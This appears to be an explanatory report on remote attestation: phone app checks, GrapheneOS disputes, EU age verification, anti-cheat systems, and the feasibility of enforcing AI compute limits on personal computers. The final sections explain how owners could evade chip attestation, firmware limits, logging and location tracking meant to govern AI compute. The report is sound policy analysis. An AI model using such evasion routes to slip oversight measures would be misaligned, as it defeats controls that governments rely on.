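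A PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the whole computer PQC-ready, because the firmware may still check updates with an older signature scheme. An attacker who could forge one of those signatures could change the code that makes the first measurement, and the TPM would then put a sound post-quantum signature on a false record.

### The December 2026 announcement

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. It also warned that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacement.

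Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so nobody outside the small group with access knows whether the discovery affects TPM signatures.

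Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. His assessment is more reassuring for banks than for a service whose adversary is a government.

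Outsiders have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's advisory, which lists algorithms operators should look for, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also takes the list to imply a break of elliptic-curve systems. According to Petersson, Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details.

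Others think the list is weak evidence. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, and that leaving another out does not in itself mean it is insecure. Google's decision is better evidence of concern about P-256. Petersson reports that its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys for websites on 15 March 2027. However, the decision concerns websites, and Google may only be acting cautiously.

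The uncertainty matters for attestation because P-256 is common in TPMs and in the security chips of phones. If Valsorda is right, owners might eventually be able to calculate their own attestation keys without opening the device, though nobody has said publicly how much computing this would take. A verifier could ask TPMs that support RSA or P-384 to sign with one of those instead, which Valsorda thinks might be good enough for now. It would also need to check that every certificate behind the signature used one of those algorithms.

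Anonymous attestation would be harder to preserve. The NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, which the elliptic-curve version of direct anonymous attestation uses. ML-DSA can't replace it, because each ML-DSA signature can be traced to one public key. A service that switched to ML-DSA and still wanted to keep its customers anonymous would have to go back to trusting a privacy CA with their identities.

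## Where attestation already enforces rules on device owners

A weakness in attestation keys matters most where services already rely on those keys, mainly on phones. Apple and Google each supply the operating system and run the service that checks it, so an app developer can check a device without handling a log or a list of hashes. *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, by Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, surveys systems from Microsoft, Samsung, Google, Huawei and Apple, all of which use a central verification service run by the maker of the device or its operating system. The researchers think this arrangement may finally bring attestation into wide use, because no one else has to maintain reference values.

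### Google's Play Integrity

An Android app that uses Play Integrity requests an assessment of the phone from Google. Google returns a verdict, and the app passes it to its developer's server, which determines the response. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

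Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels, which took their present form in May 2025:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with hardware that can attest to a key. The operating system may be unapproved. |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the manufacturer |
| Strong | Everything in the device level, plus security updates from the past year |

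The bootloader starts the operating system, and a locked bootloader starts only software with an accepted signature. A key that Google provides for the phone's secure hardware signs the evidence, as an attestation key does in a TPM. A certified phone has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and was sold with Google's malware protection.

Google expected the 2025 changes to affect about 0.4% of responses at the device level. It expected about 14.5% fewer positive responses at the strong level, because many phones had gone a year without an update. Both figures measure responses, so they don't show how many people an app turned away.

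In the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google says it offers Play Integrity so that developers can learn whether a user got the app from Google Play, whether someone has altered it, whether it is running on a certified phone or in an emulator, and whether the phone lacks recent updates. Google adds that Play Integrity itself blocks nobody. Its examples of what developers might do are fairly mild, such as asking for more proof of identity or grouping less trusted phones together on one multiplayer game server.

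Some developers refuse service altogether. In 2026, users of GrapheneOS, a version of Android hardened against attack, reported that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars remotely, though they could still drive them. Consumer Rights Wiki quotes Volkswagen's support staff as saying that the app relies on "certified Android standards" and does not support GrapheneOS or LineageOS, another independent version of Android. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that users of such systems have also lost access to banking apps and the social network X.

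### GrapheneOS's objection

GrapheneOS's developers argue that these checks exclude secure systems merely because Google has not approved them. Google's definitions support part of this. The device level has no rule about updates, so a phone running its manufacturer's software can pass three years after its last update, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. A bank concerned about known flaws could require the strong level instead, which would exclude the outdated phone, but the GrapheneOS phone would still fail.

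Certification would be difficult for GrapheneOS because some of its security changes conflict with Google's compatibility tests. GrapheneOS would also have to include Google's apps with special privileges, which many users installed it to avoid.

GrapheneOS goes further in a post reproduced in *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026), saying that Google's and Apple's systems are meant to stop people from using hardware and software the two companies haven't approved. That purpose is harder to establish, because the rules would look much the same whether the main motive was to prevent fraud or to protect Google's position. Fraudsters do run altered apps on altered phones, and a bank can't examine every version of Android. Google's list gives the bank an easy way to exclude most of them, and it also protects Google's position.

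GrapheneOS's developers also propose a remedy that uses Android's standard attestation function, which reports a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. According to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, an app developer can add GrapheneOS's official keys to the list of accepted ones and check the phone without using Google's Play Integrity servers. The app developer would then choose the reference values. This would reduce the app's dependence on Google but not eliminate it, because verifying the evidence still relies on a Google root key. It would also still exclude someone who builds an operating system at home.

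A European project called Unified Attestation offers a different replacement for Google's check. GrapheneOS called for a boycott in March 2026 because phone vendors would manage the list of approved operating systems. The main argument, according to PiunikaWeb, is that companies selling phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps.

Play Integrity has also wrongly passed modified phones whose owners used attestation keys leaked from other devices. Google says it now changes verdicts automatically when it sees evidence of a compromised key or excessive activity. A secure but unapproved phone may therefore fail the check while a modified phone with a leaked key passes, at least until Google detects the key.

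### Apple's App Attest

Apple has offered a similar check, App Attest, since 2020. The app has the device's security processor create a key, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of that app on a genuine Apple device. The developer's server checks the certificate, and the app signs its later requests with the key. A-SIT Plus, which publishes software for checking these attestations, says the server must confirm that a hash matches the developer and the app, that a counter starts at zero, and that the certificate does not come from Apple's test environment.

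Apple presents App Attest as a way for developers to confirm that requests to their servers come from legitimate copies of their apps. It warns them that App Attest can't reliably identify a device with a compromised operating system, and tells them to treat the result as one part of a risk assessment. The developer decides how a failed check affects the device's owner.

In 2026 Apple announced App Attest for the Mac, starting with macOS 27. Tsai quotes Simon Støvring, a developer who welcomed the news because it would protect the servers behind his app's "intelligence and sharing features". This is a reasonable use, because running such features costs money and, without a check, somebody could copy the server's address from the app and send it requests from their own program.

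App Attest's move to the Mac matters because Mac owners have more choices to lose. An iPhone owner cannot install another operating system, so App Attest excludes few iPhone owners who were not already excluded. A Mac owner can write a program that connects to a service, or install Linux on some models, but a service that requires App Attest will reject both. Schoen feared this change when he described rival programs imitating official ones.

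### Websites that ask for an attestation

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask a visitor's browser for an attestation. The browser would have requested a signed token from an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, and passed it to the site. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake ad clicks and cheating in games. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal as contrary to its vision of an open web.

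The engineers saw that websites might start turning away every browser without a token. They considered a "holdback", in which approved browsers would behave on some sites as if they could not attest. If the holdback covered 5% of a site's million visitors with approved browsers, rejecting everyone without a token would lose the site 50,000 of those visitors, giving it a reason to admit browsers without one. Tokens would still have been useful for statistics. But the holdback was only under consideration, and a site that valued strictness more than visitors could have accepted the loss.

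Google had abandoned the proposal by 3 November 2023, when Tsai reported the decision. The company said it would instead work on a narrower check for web content, such as video, embedded in Android apps.

Apple had already put another form of attestation on the web in 2022, with less controversy. When a website checks whether a visitor is a bot, an Apple device can offer a Private Access Token. Apple checks the device and the owner's account, and a separate company then signs the token without learning whose device it is for. Apple doesn't learn which site the owner is visiting, and the site receives only confirmation that the device passed. A visitor without a token usually gets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from bots. That is a much smaller penalty than losing a bank account, though it could grow if bots get so good at the puzzles that sites stop relying on them.

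Google returned to the idea in 2026 with reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (Doctorow, 2026) describes it as an experimental programme that will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android that don't include Google's software. Many of these users chose those versions to avoid trackers and advertisements.

### The EU's age-verification app

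The European Union is building an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. An approved issuer checks the user's age once and sends the app a batch of signed proofs. A website that needs an age check requests one of these proofs from the app. The European Commission's *Threat Model* recommends batches of thirty single-use proofs that expire within three months.

The attestation happens when the app requests a batch of proofs. The issuer must withhold them if it can't confirm that the app is genuine. A website that later receives a proof gets no information about the phone.

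The original design did not include this check. The European Commission's *Age Verification Profile*, in the version before August 2026, left app attestations out of scope, along with proofs tied to one device. It explained that an attestation would be of little use without a list of recognised app providers, and no such list existed.

The published description of the project's software, however, said that future versions would include checks by Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a request on the project's discussion page, a user urged the project to drop this plan because it would make Europeans dependent on American companies. Scytales, which was developing the app, told critics in July 2025 that Play Integrity was only one of several possible methods, according to Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks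 won't depend on Google, Apple*.

In April 2026, the European Commission asked member states to offer an age-verification app by the end of the year. Its *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) also provides for an EU list of trusted apps, which had been missing. A day later, the app project issued security guidance, the European Commission's *Production Hardening* (2026), which tells anyone publishing a version of the app to evaluate Play Integrity and App Attest. The guidance lets publishers decide whether to use them and warns that aggressive blocking can exclude legitimate users.

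The dispute resumed that summer, when one of the project's maintainers wrote that hardware-bound attestation was a requirement, "not an implementation detail we can simply drop". Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* points out that the phrase could mean either that the app must keep its keys in protected hardware or that a server must approve the whole device. A phone can meet the first requirement with any operating system that supports the hardware. Under the second, the server's list determines which operating systems people can use.

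The project answered with a revised specification and a threat model, both of which European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* dates to August 2026. The rules now stand as follows:

- Issuers must check that the app is a genuine copy of one on the Commission's list. They can use a signed attestation from the app's provider or an internal method that gives equal assurance.
- The app must keep its keys in protected hardware if the phone has it. Phones without it are still allowed, because the project judged that excluding them would be worse than accepting some copied proofs.
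- The specification does not require hardware that prevents an owner from moving proofs to another phone.

The threat model is inconsistent about Play Integrity and App Attest. One passage calls them "one example" of a way to check the app, but a later table lists setting them up among the app publisher's mandatory duties. The table cites the April guidance, which only asks publishers to evaluate them. A country that wanted to admit GrapheneOS could rely on the first passage, but a cautious one would probably follow the table, because the threat model's risk ratings assume that publishers have carried out all the duties that apply to them.

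In a post quoted in the forum thread *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation*, GrapheneOS's developers said that hardware attestation "won't achieve anything" for age verification. The project concedes much of this in its threat model. An adult can complete a check for a child sitting nearby, or set up the app on the child's phone, and the project decided that no acceptable measure would prevent this. Attestation does limit organised abuse. If an adult sells enrolments, each one serves a single real phone, whereas an altered app might pass the proofs to many customers. But that benefit comes from knowing that the app and phone are genuine, which Android's standard attestation could also establish for GrapheneOS.

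France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are testing the system in 2026. Someone with a Linux PC can use it by scanning a code with a supported phone, but there is no Linux app. The Commission's recommendation is non-binding, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* notes, but it encourages countries to make methods that follow the EU scheme compulsory. In countries that do, an adult whose phone fails the check may have few other ways to enter a restricted site.

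### Digital identity wallets

An EU regulation also requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents, by the end of 2026. Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app but member states are wary* reported growing doubt that most states would meet the deadline. A wallet can hold a person's full legal identity, so its designers have a better reason for strict checks than those of an app that proves only an age.

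The German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* describes a planned service that examines the phone and the wallet app. If the phone model has a known flaw that could let an attacker misuse the wallet, the service blocks the use of the owner's identity keys. Italy's *Wallet Unit Attestation Issuance* requires the device to be free of known security flaws before the wallet's provider issues an attestation, which is then valid for at least a month. Read literally, this rule would reject every phone as soon as someone published a flaw in its operating system, so the provider will have to decide which flaws count.

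Germany's documentation also says that its Android check needs Google Play services, the background software that Google supplies with certified phones. In *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, a member of the public asked whether this was a firm requirement, and why proof that the key was in secure hardware would not be enough. Yivi, a wallet maker, explains in *How do we know a wallet app is genuine* that one attestation covers the software and another covers the keys. A phone could hold its keys safely and still run an altered wallet that showed its owner one request and approved another.

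Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* argues that phones with the best security hardware can meet the strictest European standard. In *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*, Holwerda (2026) replies that essential services should not require an American company's operating system. The two positions are compatible, because a check can work well and still give its operator too much power over who may use a public service. Denmark and Norway offer a partial solution. Their national log-in systems support only Android and iOS phones, but citizens can use a separate physical device instead.

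### What Windows 11 requires

Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, and a processor on Microsoft's list. The installer checks only that the TPM is present, so the requirement does not involve attestation.

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, though it offered consumers a further year of security updates. The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that about 240 million PCs could become electronic waste because they could not officially upgrade to Windows 11. The TPM requirement was only one reason, since many PCs from 2016 and 2017 had a working TPM 2.0 in firmware but failed the processor requirement.

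Owners can get around the requirement. Microsoft once published a setting that allowed an upgrade with the older TPM 1.2, and Rufus, a popular free program, can prepare an installation disk that skips the checks. The checks run on a machine the owner controls and nobody else verifies the result, so the owner can change it.

### Games

Online games apply a stricter version of the same requirement. Valorant has required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11 since 2021. Battlefield 6 and Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, both released in 2025, require them too. Each game's anti-cheat software checks the PC, and Call of Duty also sends evidence from the TPM to Microsoft's cloud attestation service, so a player can't pass the check just by changing a local setting. A player whose PC fails can't play the game, or at least can't play it online.

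Anti-cheat software usually runs in the core of Windows, but a cheat that loads before Windows can hide from it. Secure Boot blocks that route, and the TPM's record shows whether Secure Boot was on. During a public test of Battlefield 6 in August 2025, its publisher, EA, said it had stopped 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with the protection in about two days. Players still filed more than 100,000 reports of suspected cheating over the same period. EA said Secure Boot was no "silver bullet", and its total does not separate attempts stopped by Secure Boot from those stopped by other defences.

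Some cheaters have switched to using a second computer, connected through an expansion card that reads the game's memory directly. PCs have a protection against such cards, but in December 2025 Riot Games, which makes Valorant, disclosed that motherboards from several large manufacturers reported it as active when it had not started properly early in the boot process. Because the fault was in the firmware, honest players also had to install an update or risk losing access to the game.

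The requirement also excludes people who are not cheating, including some who have older PCs and some who have never found the Secure Boot setting in their firmware. Linux users generally can't run these games because the anti-cheat software supports only Windows.

### Employers

Whole-device attestation is used mainly to manage workplace devices, according to Niemi and colleagues. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Samsung all run services for this. An employee whose device doesn't meet the employer's rules is locked out of company systems.

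Security products also respond when a phone fails attestation. Bitdefender's *Device Integrity checking mechanism* describes a system that raises a critical alert if an Android phone meets none of the Play Integrity levels. Changes the employee did not make can also trigger such alerts. After Google tightened its rules in May 2025, Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* listed phones that companies had enrolled by QR code among those affected.

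Objections to these checks are strongest when employees use their own phones for work, as many companies now allow. The owner then has to accept the employer's choice of operating system or carry a second phone.

### When users check the company's server

Attestation can also protect individuals from companies. Without an attestation from the server, someone who sends private messages to a cloud service has only the company's promise about how it will handle the messages.

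The messaging app Signal began using attestation in 2017 so that it could find out which of a user's contacts also have the app without its operators seeing the user's address book. The phone first checks an attestation from a protected region of the server's processor and sends the contacts only if the expected program is running there.

Apple applied the idea on a larger scale in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log that it can't secretly alter, and makes the software available for researchers to inspect. The iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers with logged software can read it. If Apple ran a version that stored people's requests, it would have to publish that version's measurement or receive no data.

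The best case for attestation is on servers, partly because they avoid many of the problems of personal devices. The company chooses all the software, so there can be one short list of acceptable measurements. The server holds other people's data and belongs to a business that has agreed to be checked in order to win customers, so no private person has to give up an operating system.

Server attestation works only if the server's owner cannot send a false report, the same property that critics disliked in PCs. Owner Override would therefore make the check useless. The company also keeps the servers in its own buildings, where it can attempt physical attacks, and the relay attacks on WhatsApp's system showed that the connection can be compromised even if the hardware is secure. Users rarely make the check themselves. An iPhone does it with software written by Apple, so most people rely on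 researchers to notice if that software stops checking properly.

### What refusal can and cannot reach

Nearly all these systems work by withholding something that another computer supplies:

| Check | Who sets the rule | What a rejected owner loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity and App Attest | The app's developer, using Google's or Apple's verdict | Some or all of the app's online service | The phone and its other apps |
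| Private Access Tokens | The website | A quick way past the bot check | The site, after a puzzle |
| EU age verification | The Commission and the issuer | New proofs of age | Sites that need no proof |
| Online games | The game's publisher | The game, or its online part | Every other program on the PC |
| Workplace checks | The employer | Company files and e-mail | Personal use of the device |

Windows 11 is the exception because its installer checks the device and blocks installation locally, on the owner's machine. It is the easiest of these checks to defeat. Game publishers, by contrast, added an outside verifier to a local check.

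Anderson's doubt that consent would remain voluntary applies most to people whose bank, employer and government all use Google's list. They may give up an operating system even though it is legal.

These services can't control a disconnected device, which can still perform any calculation its hardware allows. The EU's designers faced this problem even with proofs of age. Their system doesn't require a way to cancel a single proof once it is on a phone, so they made the proofs expire, and the phone has to get new ones from the issuer.

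## Attestation as a means of enforcing AI compute limits on personal computers

A government that had banned some kind of AI would care a great deal about what a PC calculates offline, because the calculation itself could be the offence, whereas a bank has little reason to care what a rejected customer's PC calculates offline.

The case for checking personal computers assumes that some AI system could be dangerous enough to ban, for example because it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that a PC could train or run that system. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that people could copy an illegally trained model without anyone noticing and run it on consumer graphics processors (GPUs). By then it would be too late to guard the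 data centres, so a government might want every PC to attest that it was not running the model.

The main proposals for verifying limits on AI all stop short of this.

### Where the proposals draw the line

Shavit's design would let governments check compliance with rules on training large models. Such rules often depend on the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Firmware on each data-centre AI chip would save a hash of part of its memory at random moments, and the chip would attest that it was running that firmware. Inspectors could later compare the hashes with the owner's records of what the chip had been training. Shavit works through examples from about 3×10^23 FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training, to about 10^28, without setting a single threshold. The design leaves out personal computers, because policing how citizens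 use them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

*Secure, Governable Chips*, by the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), likewise concentrates on data-centre chips, but says limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs "may be useful" if the United States ever controls their export. That condition was already partly met, since US rules of October 2023 required permission to export certain consumer GPUs, according to a later CNAS primer (2024). This is the closest any of these proposals comes to personal devices, and the aim is to control where the cards go, not what people compute on them at home.

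RAND, a US research institute, published a similar design. The blogger struct (2024) compared the two designs and found them conceptually very close to digital rights management, since both combine remote attestation with hardware that detects tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which a RAND researcher co-wrote, discusses limiting how many AI chips an owner can connect together and having chips report their location.

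A draft treaty from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the researchers chose the limit partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is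 "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

| Proposal | What it covers | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large training runs on data-centre chips; no fixed threshold | Excluded |
| CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* | Data-centre AI chips | Mostly outside; limited mechanisms possible if the US controls exports of the card |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Below both limits in normal use |

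By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold and two years to reach the 10^24 threshold. If a good gaming card does roughly a fifth of the work of an H100, it is 80 times slower than those 16 H100s together, so it would need about 584 days to reach the first threshold and about 160 years to reach the second.

Owners could exceed the limit by combining cards. This would take more than 80 in one building, or as few as 41 if each had 32 gigabytes of memory, because the draft treaty counts memory as well as speed. It also counts chips in different places that people have networked to work on one task, so thousands of volunteers who pooled their gaming PCs over the internet would break the rule. They would be much harder to find than a data centre.

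The margin also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After four years, the same ability would take 1/81 of the computation, so one gaming card could match what 16 H100s do today, even if the cards got no faster. They conclude that a treaty would have to restrict research on algorithms too, because otherwise consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Anyone who accepts their premises but rejects limits on research has to explain what should be done about personal computers instead.

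The question of enforcing compute limits on personal computers arises sooner for running models than for training them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, and the researchers accept that no treaty could stop people from using the released models. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling its use would require more invasive measures.

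### Why inspections don't carry over to homes

Shavit combines remote attestation with physical inspection, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its check for signed firmware. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for damage and missing records. A sample is enough because a large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them.

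If a share q of all chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the number of chips s that inspectors must examine to find at least one with probability p is

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit estimates that if there were ten million fast chips worldwide, catching 90% of training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

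For home PCs, the same formula gives an impractical number of inspections. Suppose 1 billion PCs each have the gaming card from the earlier example, and a group wants to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 30 days. The group needs about 20 cards, and at Shavit's rate of record-keeping, around 18 of those would hold evidence, so q is about 18 in a billion. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit more than 120 million PCs every month.

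A scheme for personal computers would therefore have to rely on remote attestation without the inspections that Shavit thinks it needs. CNAS also warns that commercial versions of the necessary technology are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation for AI chips is at an early stage, and that owners could probably get around it if nobody knew where the chips were. An owner could also decline to install the new firmware.

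### The links a personal computer would need

Several things would have to work together to show that a PC was staying within a limit on AI computation. Some already exist for other purposes.

| Link | Status for personal computers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A computer that attests to its own start-up | Exists: most recent PCs have a TPM |
| A graphics processor that attests to its identity and firmware | Exists only in data-centre products |
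| Graphics firmware that limits or logs AI computation | Absent |
| An operating system that limits or logs AI computation | Absent |
| A verifier with a list of acceptable states | Exists for games and workplaces; absent for AI limits |
| A penalty for machines that stay silent | Absent as a general rule; single services can refuse access |

A TPM's log normally covers only part of the graphics card's code. The PC's firmware records the card's start-up driver, which runs on the main processor, but not the firmware inside the card. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can sign a report of that firmware, but Nvidia does not advertise the same function for GeForce, its line of gaming cards. If Nvidia added it, the verifier would also need proof that the card was in the PC being checked, because the owner could otherwise pass the request to a card elsewhere. Attestation would also have to cover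 main processors, since many now include circuits for running AI models.

The third link is difficult even in a data centre. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a neural network or doing other heavy calculation, such as climate modelling, and so would exempt some chips from logging until somebody finds one. The categories overlap more on home computers, where games use neural networks to sharpen images and photo editors use them to remove backgrounds. An approved graphics driver passes along all of this work without distinguishing one kind from another.

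Scher and colleagues mention a cruder method for data centres. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables effectively prevents training but still lets them run models. This doesn't help with a PC that has a single graphics card, because there is no such connection to slow down.

Another of Shavit's suggestions would work on any chip. A trusted server would examine and sign each program, and the chip would run only signed programs, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved. This would in effect turn a PC into a locked system. A student who wrote a ten-line program for a graphics card would have to send it away for approval before trying it.

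Logging also poses a privacy risk on home computers. In Shavit's design, the verifier sees only hashes of the memory, but the owner has to keep the original contents in case an inspector asks what a hash stands for. Those contents are parts of a model in a data centre, but on a home PC they could include whatever was on the screen.

The operating system would have to do similar work for the main processor. Linux can log the programs it starts, but neither Linux nor Windows keeps a record that an outsider could check of how much AI calculation each program performs. An owner could also start a different operating system from a USB stick, disconnect from the network, run the forbidden model, and restart into the approved system before the next report was due.

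Enforcing a compute limit through attestation also requires a penalty for computers that fail the check. Someone with a model already on disk doesn't need any of the services that demand attestation today, so a government would have to require it for something nearly everyone wants, perhaps internet access itself. Even then, that person could run the model on a second PC kept offline.

### False alarms and silent machines

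Suppose all of these links existed, 1 billion PCs had to attest every month, and 99% of them did. Suppose also that 0.1% of those failed for innocent reasons, such as a firmware update not yet on the verifier's list, and that the machines of another 1,000 owners, who were breaking the rule, failed as well.

False alarms: 990,000,000 × 0.001 = 990,000

Share of alarms that are real: 1,000 / 991,000 ≈ 0.1%

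An investigator can't establish by telephone what a graphics card has been doing. If each alarm needed a half-day visit, the work would occupy about 25,000 people full-time, compared with about 1,000 if a ten-minute call were enough. A government that believed it was preventing a biological attack might consider 1,000 salaries a small expense.

Better lists and second attempts would reduce false alarms. If nine in ten innocent failures disappeared after a restart or an update, 99,000 false alarms would remain and 1% of alarms would be real. For half of alarms to be real, innocent PCs would have to fail no more than about once in a million reports. Even the original 0.1% failure rate may be too low, since Google expected its 2025 rule changes to affect a larger share of phone responses.

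The assumption most favorable to enforcement is that the violators' machines fail attestation. Their owners could instead exploit a flaw in an approved system after it starts, or use a computer that never reports. If they all did the latter, they would make up one in 10,000 of the 10 million machines that don't report. The rest belong to people whose PC is too old, broken, in a cupboard or offline. Treating a missing report as proof of guilt would punish 9,999 innocent owners for each guilty one, and the government could not send the letters without a register of who owns which PC. The figure of 10 million is also low, given how many PCs could not officially upgrade to Windows 11.

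### Blocking the computation in the chip

Hardware that blocks computation would deal directly with a computer that doesn't answer attestation requests, because its chip would stop working without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future AI chips, each of which would check for a current authorisation. Disabling thousands of blocks would be much harder than defeating one piece of firmware. The proposal is for the kind of AI chips that large developers commonly use, but the principle would also work on a gaming card.

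Nvidia has already tried something similar on consumer hardware. In 2021 it limited how fast some GeForce cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which Shavit cites as a precedent for enforcing rules through signed firmware. The precedent is discouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that lifted it on most of the others. A limit on AI would also be harder to implement, since the mining limit only had to detect one well-known calculation.

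Blocking makes mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example, the 990,000 innocent owners would find that their graphics cards had stopped working, instead of getting a telephone call. Blocking also would not affect the cards that people already own, so for years the simplest way around it would be to buy a second-hand card.

Nvidia publicly opposes the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in a post in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. It compares such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia accepts monitoring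 software and features like a phone's remote wipe, provided they are optional and the user controls them.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to say this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. Its security argument still has merit. Anyone who stole the power to issue or withhold authorisations could shut down hospitals' scanners as well as forbidden AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes requiring several parties to approve each authorisation, which would partly address this risk.

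The optional controls that Nvidia prefers to hardwired ones could not enforce a ban. Software that the user controls can help an honest company find its stolen chips, but, like Schoen's Owner Override, it can't force an unwilling owner to comply.

### Tracking chips abroad

In practice, governments and chip makers are focusing on the location of data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia had described this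 control, which still only reports information, as optional but is now making it a condition for some customers.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delays. In the general method, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, so a slow one doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. Voltgrid News puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but the method doesn't show what the chip is calculating.

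The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, location signals from the chip, and "attestations", which here means a company's own assurances. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking.

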